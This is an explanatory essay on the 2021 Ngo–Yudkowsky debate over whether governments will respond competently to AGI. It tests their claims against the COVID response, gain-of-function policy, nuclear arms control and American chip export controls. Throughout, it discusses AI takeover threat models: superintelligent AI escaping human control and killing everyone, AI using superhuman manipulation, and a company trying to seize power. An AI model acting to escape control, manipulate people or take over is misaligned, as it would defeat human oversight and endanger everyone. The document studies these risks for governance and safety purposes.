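# Will governments respond competently to AGI? The 2021 disagreement between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky

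## What Ngo and Yudkowsky each predicted

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Many researchers who worry about AGI are also thinking of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. They fear that people could lose control of such a system and die as a result. Even researchers who share this fear disagree about how much governments would do to prevent such a disaster. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in September 2021, about eighteen months into the COVID-19 pandemic, and both used the pandemic as evidence.

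Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. He had long held a low opinion of institutions. His book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which MIRI lists as background to the debate, sets out the view that institutions often fail at important tasks even when people know what to do and have the means to do it. This view is often called civilizational inadequacy. In a March 2022 podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan introduced Ngo as an OpenAI researcher on AI governance and forecasting who had earlier been a research engineer at DeepMind.

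Their exchange belongs to the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations, a series of debates that MIRI hosted on Discord, a chat service. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, moderated. Bensinger published the logs in *2021 MIRI Conversations* in chronological order, with so little editing that hedges, retractions and second thoughts remain. The participants mostly discussed how AI systems think, and politics was a minor topic. Ngo said that he felt less of an expert on geopolitics and found it more sensitive to make public claims about.

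In a note at the start of the first log, "Ngo and Yudkowsky", Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe any of his arguments as his "main" or "key" one. He explained that what he argues depends on where the other person gets stuck. For example, he made his remarks about governments because Ngo asked.

The question still mattered to the larger debate because Yudkowsky thought that, at best, only a few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years. Somebody would have to use that time to stop everyone else from building a version that destroyed the world. On 8 September Ngo suggested two political routes. One was to monitor all potential AGI projects so well that the United States and China could work jointly without either suspecting the other of racing in private. The other was to produce demonstrations of the danger alarming enough to make the key decision-makers hold progress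 back. Yudkowsky rejected both. He replied that monitoring strict enough to work was not politically feasible, and that anything weaker would fail once the know-how spread. He took Ngo's demonstrations to mean arguments produced by an AI. An AI that persuasive would be practising superhuman manipulation, which he thought was about the worst domain in which to try to align one. If he was right, preventing disaster depended almost entirely on technical alignment, which he considered far from solved.

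### Yudkowsky: no reaction, or the wrong one

On 14 September, after a long argument about the theory of rational choice, Ngo returned to politics. He asked what frightening events might make governments take AI more seriously than they had taken COVID, and whether any of them would come before AGI. Yudkowsky replied that he had no specific forecast, only scepticism towards people who imagine helpful reactions from "some alternate nicer political universe". He was willing to rule out deep cooperation between the United States and China before any disaster, saying that nothing like it had ever happened. After a break he became more definite and made three claims that need to be tested separately.

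Yudkowsky thought the most likely reaction was none. He expected governments to prepare for AGI, before it killed anyone, about as well as they had prepared for the 2007 mortgage crisis before any mortgages defaulted. He was not sure he would put this above 50%, but he thought it far more probable than any other forecast with as little detail. When Ngo asked him to clarify, he said that any single named government, such as the American or the British, had a more than 50% chance of not reacting in an advance, coordinated way. He thought two cabinet officials somewhere might have a high-level discussion. The two estimates are compatible because it is less likely that every government fails to react than that one particular government does.

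To prove Yudkowsky wrong, a single government would have to deal with AI more effectively than governments had dealt with pandemics before 2020 or mortgage defaults before 2007. That standard is low, but many countries had pandemic plans in 2019, so a government could open an AI office and publish a strategy without meeting it. MIRI's index of the conversations summarizes his prediction as governments "won't prepare for, coordinate around, or otherwise competently engage with" AI, which omits both his hedge and this standard.

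If a government did react, Yudkowsky expected it to do harm. He asked what way of thinking could have led anyone to predict that the American response to a major pandemic would include the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) forbidding hospitals to run their own COVID tests. He conceded that nobody could have predicted exactly that. The best rule he had found was that a government will show a staggering level of incompetence, "doing exactly the wrong thing, in some unpredictable specific way". He claimed only that someone following this rule would not have been surprised by events. But almost any large public programme contains some blunder that nobody foresaw, so finding one does little to confirm the rule. The rule can be tested only by asking whether the response as a whole made matters worse.

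Yudkowsky also said that the best case on record was the cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union to avoid nuclear war. The two provoked each other constantly, but both understood that they had to avoid a full nuclear exchange, planned accordingly, and even installed a direct line between their leaders. Yudkowsky accepted this as an upper bound on what was attainable, since it had happened within the past hundred years, but he doubted that governments could still achieve it. He thought that if no such hotline already existed, the United States and Russia would now be unable to set one up. One reader on LessWrong, the forum that published the log, objected that governments cooperate more than this, citing the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals and the joint action of central banks in 2008. The same reader gave a ban on dangerous AGI research virtually no chance, because the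 technology has great military value and cheating would be easy.

Yudkowsky did not think that better political conditions would make human survival more likely than not. Ngo asked him to imagine a world in which only two governments could ever build AGI, and another in which the United States was ten years ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that both would be vastly safer, but that he would not put humanity's chance of survival above 50% in either. His pessimism about survival is therefore distinct from his pessimism about governments, and much of it would remain even if there were evidence that governments are more competent than he expected.

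### Ngo: a different lesson, and a forecast

Ngo replied that COVID also supported another lesson, that governments will restrict new technologies, "even at colossal expense", when there is even a small risk of large harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. He thought Ngo had taken a massive failure and picked the abstract description that made it sound like a promise of success next time. Ngo answered that the lesson was not his "mainline prediction" and that he had offered it to show that Yudkowsky's reading "cherrypicks pessimistic interpretations".

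Each then cited evidence that did not fit the other's lesson well. Yudkowsky pointed to the FDA's rule on tests and to the lack of a global ban on gain-of-function research, which means experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly, or that may be expected to. (Scientists disagree about what the category includes. According to *Gain-of-function research*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, some virologists define it so strictly that no such experiment has ever taken place.) Ngo asked what could have led anyone to forecast that many countries would impose lockdowns of unprecedented severity. "Well, I didn't!" Yudkowsky replied. He had expected the virus to spread everywhere and had not realised that lockdowns were an option. His low expectations had led him to underestimate how much governments would do, whether or not they did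 it well.

In the comments, a reader named Vaniver objected that Ngo had not really answered the charge, because a world that matched Ngo's lesson would have no gain-of-function research, and the actual world does. Ngo replied that strong forces oppose technological progress and have held back technologies such as nuclear power, vaccines and genetic engineering. But he wrote that if these forces were even roughly rational, a ban on gain-of-function research would have been among their first priorities, and that the ban they did once obtain had not lasted. He was therefore defending the claim that serious opposition to AI might matter, which is much weaker than the claim that governments will stop the right things.

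Ngo made his actual forecast on 25 September, in a document that *Ngo and Yudkowsky* reproduces with comments from Yudkowsky and others. To compare measures that might reduce the risk from AGI, he asked how seriously decision-makers would have to take the danger, and how powerful and capable they would have to be, for each measure to make a difference. He combined the answers into a single quantity, "competent power", which reflects both how much effort a response involves and how well people apply it, and he used past undertakings as rough reference points. He warned that he had only just invented the framework.

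On that scale, he thought it likely that efforts to reduce AI risk would match the fight against COVID, and plausible, but not likely, that they would match the fight against climate change. His forecast covered "governments and wider society", so safety research at companies and universities counts as well as legislation. Because the measure includes competence, a large but badly aimed programme would score lower than its budget suggests.

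Ngo expected the arguments for alignment to become much stronger as researchers found more compelling examples of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He had no firm view on how striking the worst examples before a catastrophe would be, but he thought that finding and publicising them would be unusually effective advocacy. He believed more generally that problems become easier to understand and solve as they get closer and more concrete, and that this was a key reason so many past predictions of doom had failed. The arguments could strengthen in this way without a disaster, but they would do so fastest after warning shots, which are harmful but survivable events that show a larger danger is real. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, later argued that COVID was a warning shot for biological risk, and he was not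 encouraged by what followed it.

At the end of the document, Ngo conceded that, even allowing for this effect, the measures he had considered needed more competent power than his original optimism about AI governance could justify. He now rated the risk from AI higher than before, although Yudkowsky's arguments about how advanced AI would think had convinced him less than he expected. Six months later he told Filan that explaining his views on governance to Yudkowsky had shown him how much detail those views lacked. Ngo still expected a substantial effort but no longer assumed that it would be enough, so by then the two men disagreed less than their quarrel over COVID suggests.

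### Takeoff speed

In the same document, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky expected so little from governments because he had a lower opinion of their competence than Ngo did and expected a faster takeoff. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having modest economic effects to being able to overpower humanity. It determines how much governments see before they have to act, so two people with the same opinion of politicians could still disagree about what politicians will do.

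The difference became clear when Ngo asked whether the Soviet-American ceiling would still apply in a world that had gone through a century's worth of change in a decade and whose people were ten times richer. Yudkowsky did not expect such a world to arrive. "I expect AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars are commercialized", he wrote. In a comment dated 14 November, he said he had put this incautiously and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that". He had explained the thought better in an earlier version, from 5 September. There he guessed that less than five years would separate AI of roughly human ability from AI that could destroy the world if run at a larger scale. He thought companies might well be able to build a self-driving car in that time, but regulators would not have finished approving it.

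Soares suggested that Ngo expected the relevant politics to happen after a hundred years' worth of progress in ten years, when everyone would be much richer and there would already have been a couple of warning shots. Yudkowsky, in Soares's summary, expected it to happen "the day after tomorrow", with realistic chatbot conversation as the only sort of warning. Ngo gave the summary a thumbs-up.

Yudkowsky was not fully confident in this view. He said that if AI systems raised economic output for years without becoming dangerous, he would have no right to protest. In November he added that he had understated his doubts that this would happen, and that five years of such systems in actual use would be a very pleasant surprise. When Ngo pointed out that OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, then a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time), Yudkowsky answered that it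 had not done much for GDP.

Yudkowsky expected AI to have little effect on the economy until it was strong enough to ignore regulation, because he believed that bureaucracy limits growth more than technology does. He said that cheap factory-built houses and quickly designed vaccines were already possible, but rules kept them from people, and AI would meet the same obstacles. His low opinion of governments therefore also supported his prediction of a fast takeoff, which would in turn give governments less time to notice anything. Ngo agreed that regulatory barriers were a huge problem, but did not think they were nearly severe enough to produce a fast takeoff. He admitted that he had no strong argument for this.

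Ngo did not think a slower takeoff would be enough to ensure a competent response. He told Filan in 2022 that he expected a noticeable build-up to AGI, but could not say whether it would last more than a couple of years. The world had needed decades to take global warming seriously, and months or years to change its thinking about the coronavirus. He saw no real prospect that people would react fast enough to AGI unless they started preparing in advance.

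## What the pandemic and gain-of-function research show

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about the pandemic while it was still going on, and both worked from memory. Auditors and public inquiries have since reconstructed much of what happened, and their findings change how well the pandemic supports the lesson each man drew from it.

### The blocked tests

American hospitals often make diagnostic tests for their own use. Before 2020 the FDA mostly did not require permission for these tests, but it took the view that each one needed permission in a declared emergency. On 4 February 2020 the health secretary made the declaration that let the FDA grant such permissions, called emergency use authorisations, for COVID tests. The procedure is meant to get products to patients faster by requiring less evidence than a full approval, but it added a step for hospitals that would normally have needed no permission.

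The FDA issued its first authorisation that day, to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which began sending out test kits on 6 February. By 10 February ten public health laboratories had reported that one component did not work, and two days later the number was 26. *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that no other test was available outside the CDC until 29 February.

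The FDA was slow to notice how little testing was going on. It dealt with test developers, not the laboratories that used the tests, and it assumed that dozens of laboratories were running the CDC's kit. According to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), a review by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the FDA learned from the news media that this was wrong. The FDA asked the CDC about it on 21 February, and the CDC replied that seven public health laboratories were using the kit and that, together with its own laboratories in Atlanta, they were meeting the country's needs. Three days later the laboratories' association asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. On 26 February the FDA allowed laboratories to leave out the kit's faulty component, and on 29 February, nineteen days after the first complaints, it let qualified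 laboratories start testing before applying for authorization.

The kits failed for mundane reasons. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes a lead laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of $200,000 to $300,000 a year. Its lead scientist asked for about twenty more people and got about thirteen, some part-time. Outside manufacturers needed at least two weeks to supply the viral material for checking the test, so another CDC laboratory made it alongside the test's own ingredients, although it normally kept the two apart to avoid contamination. The CDC then shipped kits before finishing quality control. An FDA official who inspected the laboratories blamed contamination during manufacturing, while the later audit concluded only that nobody could rule it out.

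Yudkowsky said in brief that the FDA banned hospitals from using their well-established in-house tests while the CDC's own tests were giving bad results. This is right in substance. For most of February a hospital could not lawfully diagnose patients with a test of its own, and the one authorised test did not work in most of the places that had received it. But "banned" is imprecise, because any laboratory could have applied for an authorisation, though many did not know this. "Well-established" is also imprecise, since the virus was only weeks old and developers had trouble getting samples of it. Of 226 developers who told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they had tried to get material for checking their tests, 173 had found it at least somewhat hard. The FDA told GAO that no developer except the CDC had sent it a set of clinical validation data before the end of February.

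Nobody knows how many hospitals would have been testing in mid-February without the rule. The number would probably have been small at first, because in the week after the FDA relaxed the rule, only seven laboratories notified it that they would start testing, and 65 had notified it by late March. The FDA's fear of bad tests also had some basis. In March it relaxed the rules for antibody tests, which show past infection. Manufacturers had 164 unauthorised ones on the market by the end of April, and the FDA had to take action against some of those it had let through. But a few inaccurate tests in February would have done far less harm than having almost no tests while the virus spread.

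South Korea avoided the mistake. After running short of tests during a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, it created a fast approval route for tests from private companies. Its regulators approved the first COVID-19 test through this route on 4 February 2020, the same day the FDA authorised the CDC's test.

### Lockdowns and the differences between countries

Ngo's counterexample was also real. By early April 2020, governments in more than 90 countries and territories had asked or ordered some 3.9 billion people, about half of humanity, to stay at home, according to a count by Agence France-Presse. India gave more than 1.3 billion people around four hours' notice of its lockdown. School closures affected more than 1.5 billion students, according to UNESCO. Hardly anyone would have forecast this in 2019, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had not.

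But Ngo's lesson was about governments restricting new technologies to avert a small risk of large harm. Lockdowns restricted ordinary life, and governments imposed them when the harm was already under way. They are good evidence that governments will accept enormous disruption in an emergency, but much weaker evidence that governments would accept it beforehand, based on an argument.

The British record supports this distinction. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the conclusions that its chair, Heather Hallett, reached after hearing 166 witnesses on how the country's four governments made decisions. Hallett called the response "too little, too late". The British government issued advice on social distancing on 16 March 2020 and imposed a lockdown on 23 March. Modelling showed that about 23,000 fewer people would have died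 in England by 1 July if the lockdown had started a week earlier. Hallett also concluded that if restrictions had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Part of the severity that Ngo pointed to therefore resulted from earlier inaction.

In a statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett said that "February 2020 was a lost month" and that the governments had relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was prepared. This is close to how Yudkowsky expects governments to behave before a disaster, but what they did next does not fit how he expects them to react. Hallett rejected the criticism that the lockdown was a mistake and found that the lockdowns of 2020 and 2021 had undoubtedly saved lives. The governments acted late and had no plan for ending the restrictions, but their response was roughly right.

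Other governments did much better. Taiwan began checking passengers arriving from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and recorded seven COVID deaths in 2020, in a population of more than 23 million. By mid-2022 the United States had recorded about 3,000 deaths per million people, and Australia fewer than 400. People still disagree about whether Australia's closed borders and repeated lockdowns were justified, and a count of deaths cannot settle that. Even so, a rule that "the government" will do exactly the wrong thing does not explain why results differed so much between governments.

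### Vaccines

Yudkowsky complained that bureaucracy holds up vaccines that people could already design in a day. He was nearly right about the design time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on the sequence for its vaccine two days later. Trials, manufacturing and review took most of the following eleven months. British regulators authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, and the FDA followed on 11 December. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps.

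Governments did much to make this possible. Lalani and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, found that the American government had spent at least $31.9 billion on these vaccines by March 2022, most of it to buy doses. By ordering in advance, it took on much of the risk that a vaccine would fail, so companies could expand production before they had trial results.

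Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved vary widely. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) used a model to estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million COVID deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis et al., 2025) used more cautious assumptions and estimated about 2.5 million lives saved from 2020 to 2024. Even by the lower estimate, vaccination was one of the most useful things governments did in the pandemic.

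Fast vaccines fit Ngo's lesson no better than Yudkowsky's, because regulators let a new technology through at record speed. A better example for Ngo came a few months later. In April 2021, American health agencies halted use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine for ten days after six of the nearly seven million people who had received it developed a rare kind of blood clot. The agencies restricted a new technology because of a small risk, despite the drawbacks of doing so in the middle of a pandemic.

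### Gain-of-function research since 2014

Yudkowsky's other example is gain-of-function research. In 2011 two teams, both with American public funding, made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics asked what would happen if such a virus escaped. On 17 October 2014, after a run of accidents in federal laboratories involving anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox, the American government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

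The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for most American biomedical research, later let ten of them go ahead. On 19 December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause. From then on, a panel in the health department had to review any proposal likely to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. In its early years the panel saw only a handful of proposals, because the agencies that wanted to fund the work decided which ones to refer.

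US policy on gain-of-function research changed slowly after COVID. At the end of 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding work on potential pandemic pathogens in countries of concern, such as China. In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy on risky pathogen research, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it did, President Trump signed an executive order that went much further. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and suspended such funding in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy. In July 2025 the NIH suspended dozens of pathogen studies.

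The order gave officials 120 days to produce the new policy, but the deadline passed in early September 2025 without one. For privately funded research, the order required only a strategy, with proposals for legislation where the government lacked authority. The suspension did not apply to foreign laboratories that received no American money, and a later president could revoke it. It was still a far stronger measure than one would expect from Yudkowsky's 2021 remarks, but it came more than five years after the pandemic began and fell well short of the "effective and globally coordinated ban" that he complained was missing.

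### How well the two lessons fit

The table compares the four observations with the lessons that the two men drew in 2021.

| Observation | Yudkowsky: governments do nothing, or exactly the wrong thing | Ngo: governments restrict risky new technology, even at great expense |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked tests, February 2020 | Expected, though not in this particular form | Expected: a regulator held back unreviewed tests for fear of errors |
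| Lockdowns | Unexpected, though the delay before them fits | Expected in their cost, but they restricted people and not a technology |
| Fast vaccines | Unexpected | Unexpected, apart from the later halts over blood clots |
| Continued gain-of-function research | Expected | Unexpected, apart from the measures of 2014 and 2025 |

The blocked tests are expected under both lessons, so they do not favor either one, although Yudkowsky treated them as a point against Ngo's. Gain-of-function research is the best case for distinguishing the two lessons, and Vaniver pressed Ngo on it. Vaniver also suspected that Ngo had written down a lesson without asking what the world would look like if it were true.

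Ngo replied that opposition to technology is strong but not rational, and based this partly on the earlier ban. Calling it a ban overstated the evidence for his view, because the 2014 measure only paused funding for work on three kinds of virus, and the NIH exempted almost half of the projects it had stopped. The events of 2025 support him better than anything he could cite in 2021.

His defence has a drawback, however. If governments are willing to restrict technology but choose their targets badly, their willingness should do little to reassure someone worried about AGI. They might restrict useful medical software and leave the most dangerous training runs alone. Strong but indiscriminate opposition to technology would produce many of the blunders that Yudkowsky predicts.

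Yudkowsky's lesson fits the response as a whole less well. Someone who expected governments to do exactly the wrong thing would have predicted that they would obstruct the vaccines or decline to pay for them. Blunders within the vaccine programme, such as some countries' slow start to giving out doses, are not enough to support the rule. His simpler prediction, that governments do little before people start to die, fits the British and American records much better, though not Taiwan's or South Korea's.

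### Whether warning shots change policy

The debate continued in 2022. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares wrote that in early 2021 he had told people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, to do everything they could to make governments sane about biological risk, as practice for AI. He thought biological risk should have been the easier problem, because a pandemic had just killed millions of people and he saw little behind gain-of-function research except a few scientists who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial forces behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by his account, the effort on biological risk had achieved "approximately nothing".

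Soares considered the objection that the movement's advisers were still young and would have more influence in twenty years. He had some sympathy for it, but he thought anyone who relied on governments to start taking the danger seriously had to explain why sensible advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

The replies disputed both his evidence and his inference. One reader recalled that Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill, and another replied that smaller sums seemed to have survived. A reader in Britain had the opposite impression from the pandemic, that influencing policy was easy and too few people tried. Others listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including the Y2K computer bug, asteroids and the weapons the Soviet Union left behind, which the United States paid to secure and dismantle. A defender of Soares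 answered that AGI is harder than any of these, so relying on governments would mean expecting one of them to do better than any government ever has. The defender added that after COVID, governments had not even matched their own past record.

Another reader asked whether Soares would change his estimate if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. The broad American restriction took less than three years. That weakens the claim that a warning shot achieves nothing, but a delay of several years would be fatal if AI advanced as fast as Yudkowsky expected.

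Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that COVID had made him more pessimistic too. In 2019 he had been "50-50" on whether humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very large stakes. He thought there was a good chance that the world would respond to AI in a totally unproductive way, even if everyone agreed about the danger. But he still rated the chance of a political solution well above Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall chance of survival, and he thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how forcefully governments would react to a company that tried to take over the world.

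One reader of Christiano's list, who had seen government decision-making from the inside, replied that the early responses to COVID had ranged from highly incompetent in the United States to quite competent in Taiwan. He put the gap between a typical response and a good one at one or two standard deviations, so a bad response was not inevitable. He added that most governments facing a new crisis copy another government. If so, a few competent governments could matter a great deal.

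A second reader suspected that Taiwan did well because it had been through SARS in 2003, and that no government would have comparable experience of AI. He also thought COVID was the easier problem, since a virus cannot plan against the people fighting it and masks and closed borders are cheap by comparison. But his point about SARS counts against Soares's argument. SARS was a warning shot for Taiwan, as MERS was for South Korea, and both governments used the following years to prepare. A frightening but limited AI disaster could lead governments to prepare in the same way, if they had enough time afterward. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such events now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, and that almost nobody is working out what to do when one happens.

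People would also have to agree on what they had seen. In a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a reader quotes the essayist Gwern, who argues that a warning shot is a conclusion and not an observation, because anyone who wants to can call an incident a minor bug if nothing terrible happened. COVID was terrible, but people still dispute what it means for laboratory research because nobody has settled whether the virus came from a laboratory. People who think it did see the pandemic as a direct warning about risky experiments, while those who think it came from an animal market can see it as a reason to do more research on dangerous viruses. The survival of gain-of-function research is therefore a less clear test of how governments respond to warnings than Soares made it out to be.

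## How much effort would be needed: arms control and chip controls

Ngo forecast a COVID-sized effort, and whether that would be enough depends on what it has to achieve. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he roughly ranked eight efforts by competent power, looking mainly at the American contribution, and placed three possible measures against AI risk on the same scale.

| Undertaking, from least to most competent power | Ngo's notes | AI measure he placed at this level |
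|---|---|---|
| Bans on chemical and biological weapons | – | The US and China prevent any other country from becoming a leader in AI |
| COVID | mRNA vaccines, lockdowns, mask mandates | – |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | – | – |
| International Space Station | Cost to the US of about $75 billion | – |
| Climate change | US spending of more than $154 billion, "but not very effectively" | The US and China enforce a ban on AI above a certain level of autonomy |
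| Project Apollo | $156 billion in 2019 dollars, and 400,000 workers at its peak | The US and China launch a joint AGI project in good faith |
| First World War | – | – |
| Second World War | – | – |

Ngo called the three placements "wild speculations". His ranking of the undertakings does not follow their cost, since closing much of the economy in 2020 cost the United States far more than a space station. He ranked Apollo above climate change although spending on the two was almost equal, presumably because he thought the money for Apollo was better spent.

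His forecast is discouraging when compared with this scale. He thought a COVID-sized effort was likely, but that would be enough only for the first measure. A ban on highly autonomous AI would take an effort of a size he considered plausible but unlikely, and a joint project would take a larger effort than he expected.

Yudkowsky thought even these requirements were too low. He wrote that an effort on the scale of the Second World War "starts to buy significant amounts of time", and that nothing close to it would happen before the world ended. He also found Ngo's order strange, because two governments can set up a joint project by themselves, while the other measures have to be forced on countries that do not want them. In his view, political coordination gets harder with each country that has to take part, and quickly becomes impossible if their elites and populations are unwilling.

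Ngo cited a possible precedent for joint projects. He had read that Kennedy and Johnson offered the Soviet Union a shared Moon mission and that Khrushchev came close to accepting. He was not sure how reliable the story was, but it surprised him because he had seen the space race as purely a contest for prestige.

### Keeping other countries from leading in AI

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply over the first measure. Ngo ranked it level with the bans on chemical and biological weapons, at the bottom of the scale. Yudkowsky called this "wholly false" and ranked it near the First World War, six places higher.

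Yudkowsky argued that an AI ban would have more losers than the ban on chemical weapons. People found chemical weapons awful, and nobody was making large profits from the equipment for producing them, so governments could see a common interest in a ban. AI is easier to build and far more profitable. He thought the United States and China would have to shut down chip factories and large computing clusters in many countries, including some American allies, and prevent anyone from replacing them. Those countries would be especially reluctant to sign a treaty that let the two great powers carry on. He compared it to banning advanced metal-forging so that nobody could overtake the United States and China in making aeroplanes, and he expected it to require credible threats of military action against former allies.

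Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term risks of AI and commented on both conversations, agreed that a ban on AI would be much harder than one on chemical weapons. He thought states had agreed to ban chemical weapons largely because they had little military value, and even so, some states have used them since. But he rejected the comparison with metal-forging, because forges are cheap and exist all over the world, while the most advanced chips come from a single global supply chain. If dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power, whoever controls that chain can control AI. Shulman added that sharing the benefits with allies and letting them monitor American compliance would reduce the conflict. The problem would be much worse if dangerous AI needed little computing power.

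On 4 October Yudkowsky wrote that this had changed his mind somewhat. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so controlling AI chips might take only the level of cooperation seen in the First World War, rather than the Second. He had already put Ngo's measure near the First World War level nine days earlier, so it is hard to tell how far his estimate moved. He still worried that other countries would copy the supply chain, even if their chips were slightly older, and that stopping them would mean firing missiles at new factories.

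The two then tried to estimate how long a copy would take. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if aliens carried off some of ASML's staff. Shulman extended the question to the company's many suppliers and guessed that the world would take between two and ten years to rebuild the capacity, which Yudkowsky found reasonable. China alone had already spent tens of billions of dollars trying, without success. Shulman thought a trillion dollars would give it a much better chance, though much of the money might be wasted.

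Some of the original gap arose because Ngo and Yudkowsky read the measure differently. Ngo wrote about stopping other countries from leading. As an example, he said in the next conversation that he thought serious American pressure would have made Britain back down if it had seriously tried to block Google's purchase of DeepMind. That pressure might well keep Britain from leading. But Yudkowsky meant stopping anyone from building a dangerous system, which the pressure would not achieve, because a country can be years behind the leader and still build one.

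### What weapons treaties achieved

When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again, Ngo argued that governments would have clearer options once people understood AI development better. He said nobody could have described a good plan for nuclear arms control before anyone knew how to enrich uranium, and that limits on computing power had likewise seemed unimportant when algorithms appeared to matter most. Yudkowsky replied that having more parts to interfere with does not make a complicated technology easier to control, although he accepted that the chip supply chain might be an exception.

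Ngo then used Yudkowsky's way of reasoning against him. He said that if someone in the 1930s had told Yudkowsky what would happen with nuclear weapons over the next eighty years, Yudkowsky would have called it "insanely optimistic". In Ngo's account, he would have predicted from the trend in technology that, thirty years after the first bomb, people would be building bombs in their back yards and governments would be too incompetent to stop them. Ngo admitted that he could not have answered this argument at the time.

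Yudkowsky partly accepted the point. He said that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well compared with earlier history, because the great powers became serious and stopped fighting the largest wars they could. But he thought the reasons did not carry over to AI. He argued that nobody has an incentive to start a nuclear war. Many countries have no uranium to mine, centrifuges were hard to build outside the most developed countries, and the few great powers did not want the weapons to spread. Bombs also did not produce "streams of gold" that grew until, at some unpredictable point, they ignited the atmosphere.

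Ngo objected that nuclear power is also lucrative in many ways. Yudkowsky answered that reactors were like narrow AI. Some designs help countries get weapons, but raising a reactor's output to get more electricity never suddenly ends the world. This is his best argument against the nuclear analogy, because it applies even to a careful government. Unless a government knows where the danger begins, it can't stop just short of it, and has to give up profits it might have earned safely.

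Nuclear arms control has also been a partial success. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it and built weapons, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived having nine nuclear-armed states, but if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, it would not survive one comparable failure.

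The ban on biological weapons was less successful. After agreeing to it in the 1970s, the Soviet Union built what Shulman called the largest bioweapons programme ever, and the United States could not be sure that the programme existed. Shulman said the treaty had no means of verification because the great powers did not care much about these weapons. It also allowed "defensive" research that he considered about as bad as the offensive kind. He thought verification had worked for nuclear and chemical weapons. Ngo's lowest level, "as hard as banning chemical and biological weapons", therefore combines a ban that governments meant to enforce with one that they did not, and a measure at that level could resemble either.

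Shulman drew a parallel with AI, where governments might sign a pleasant, unenforced statement of safety principles and then all build AGI in dangerous ways without admitting it. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE". Governments and companies have since signed several unenforceable declarations on AI safety, so the first part of Shulman's scenario was a good guess.

### American chip controls

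Shulman's argument about chips has been tested in practice since October 2022, when the American government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The aim was national advantage. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, describes the controls as part of a geopolitical effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier AI, whether for military or civilian use. Because the controls do not limit what American companies may build, they are evidence about whether governments can control the supply chain, but not about whether governments will restrain themselves.

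China has not caught up in hardware. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study the chip designer Huawei's Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated its power capacity from its cooling equipment and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled it. They concluded that it held the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

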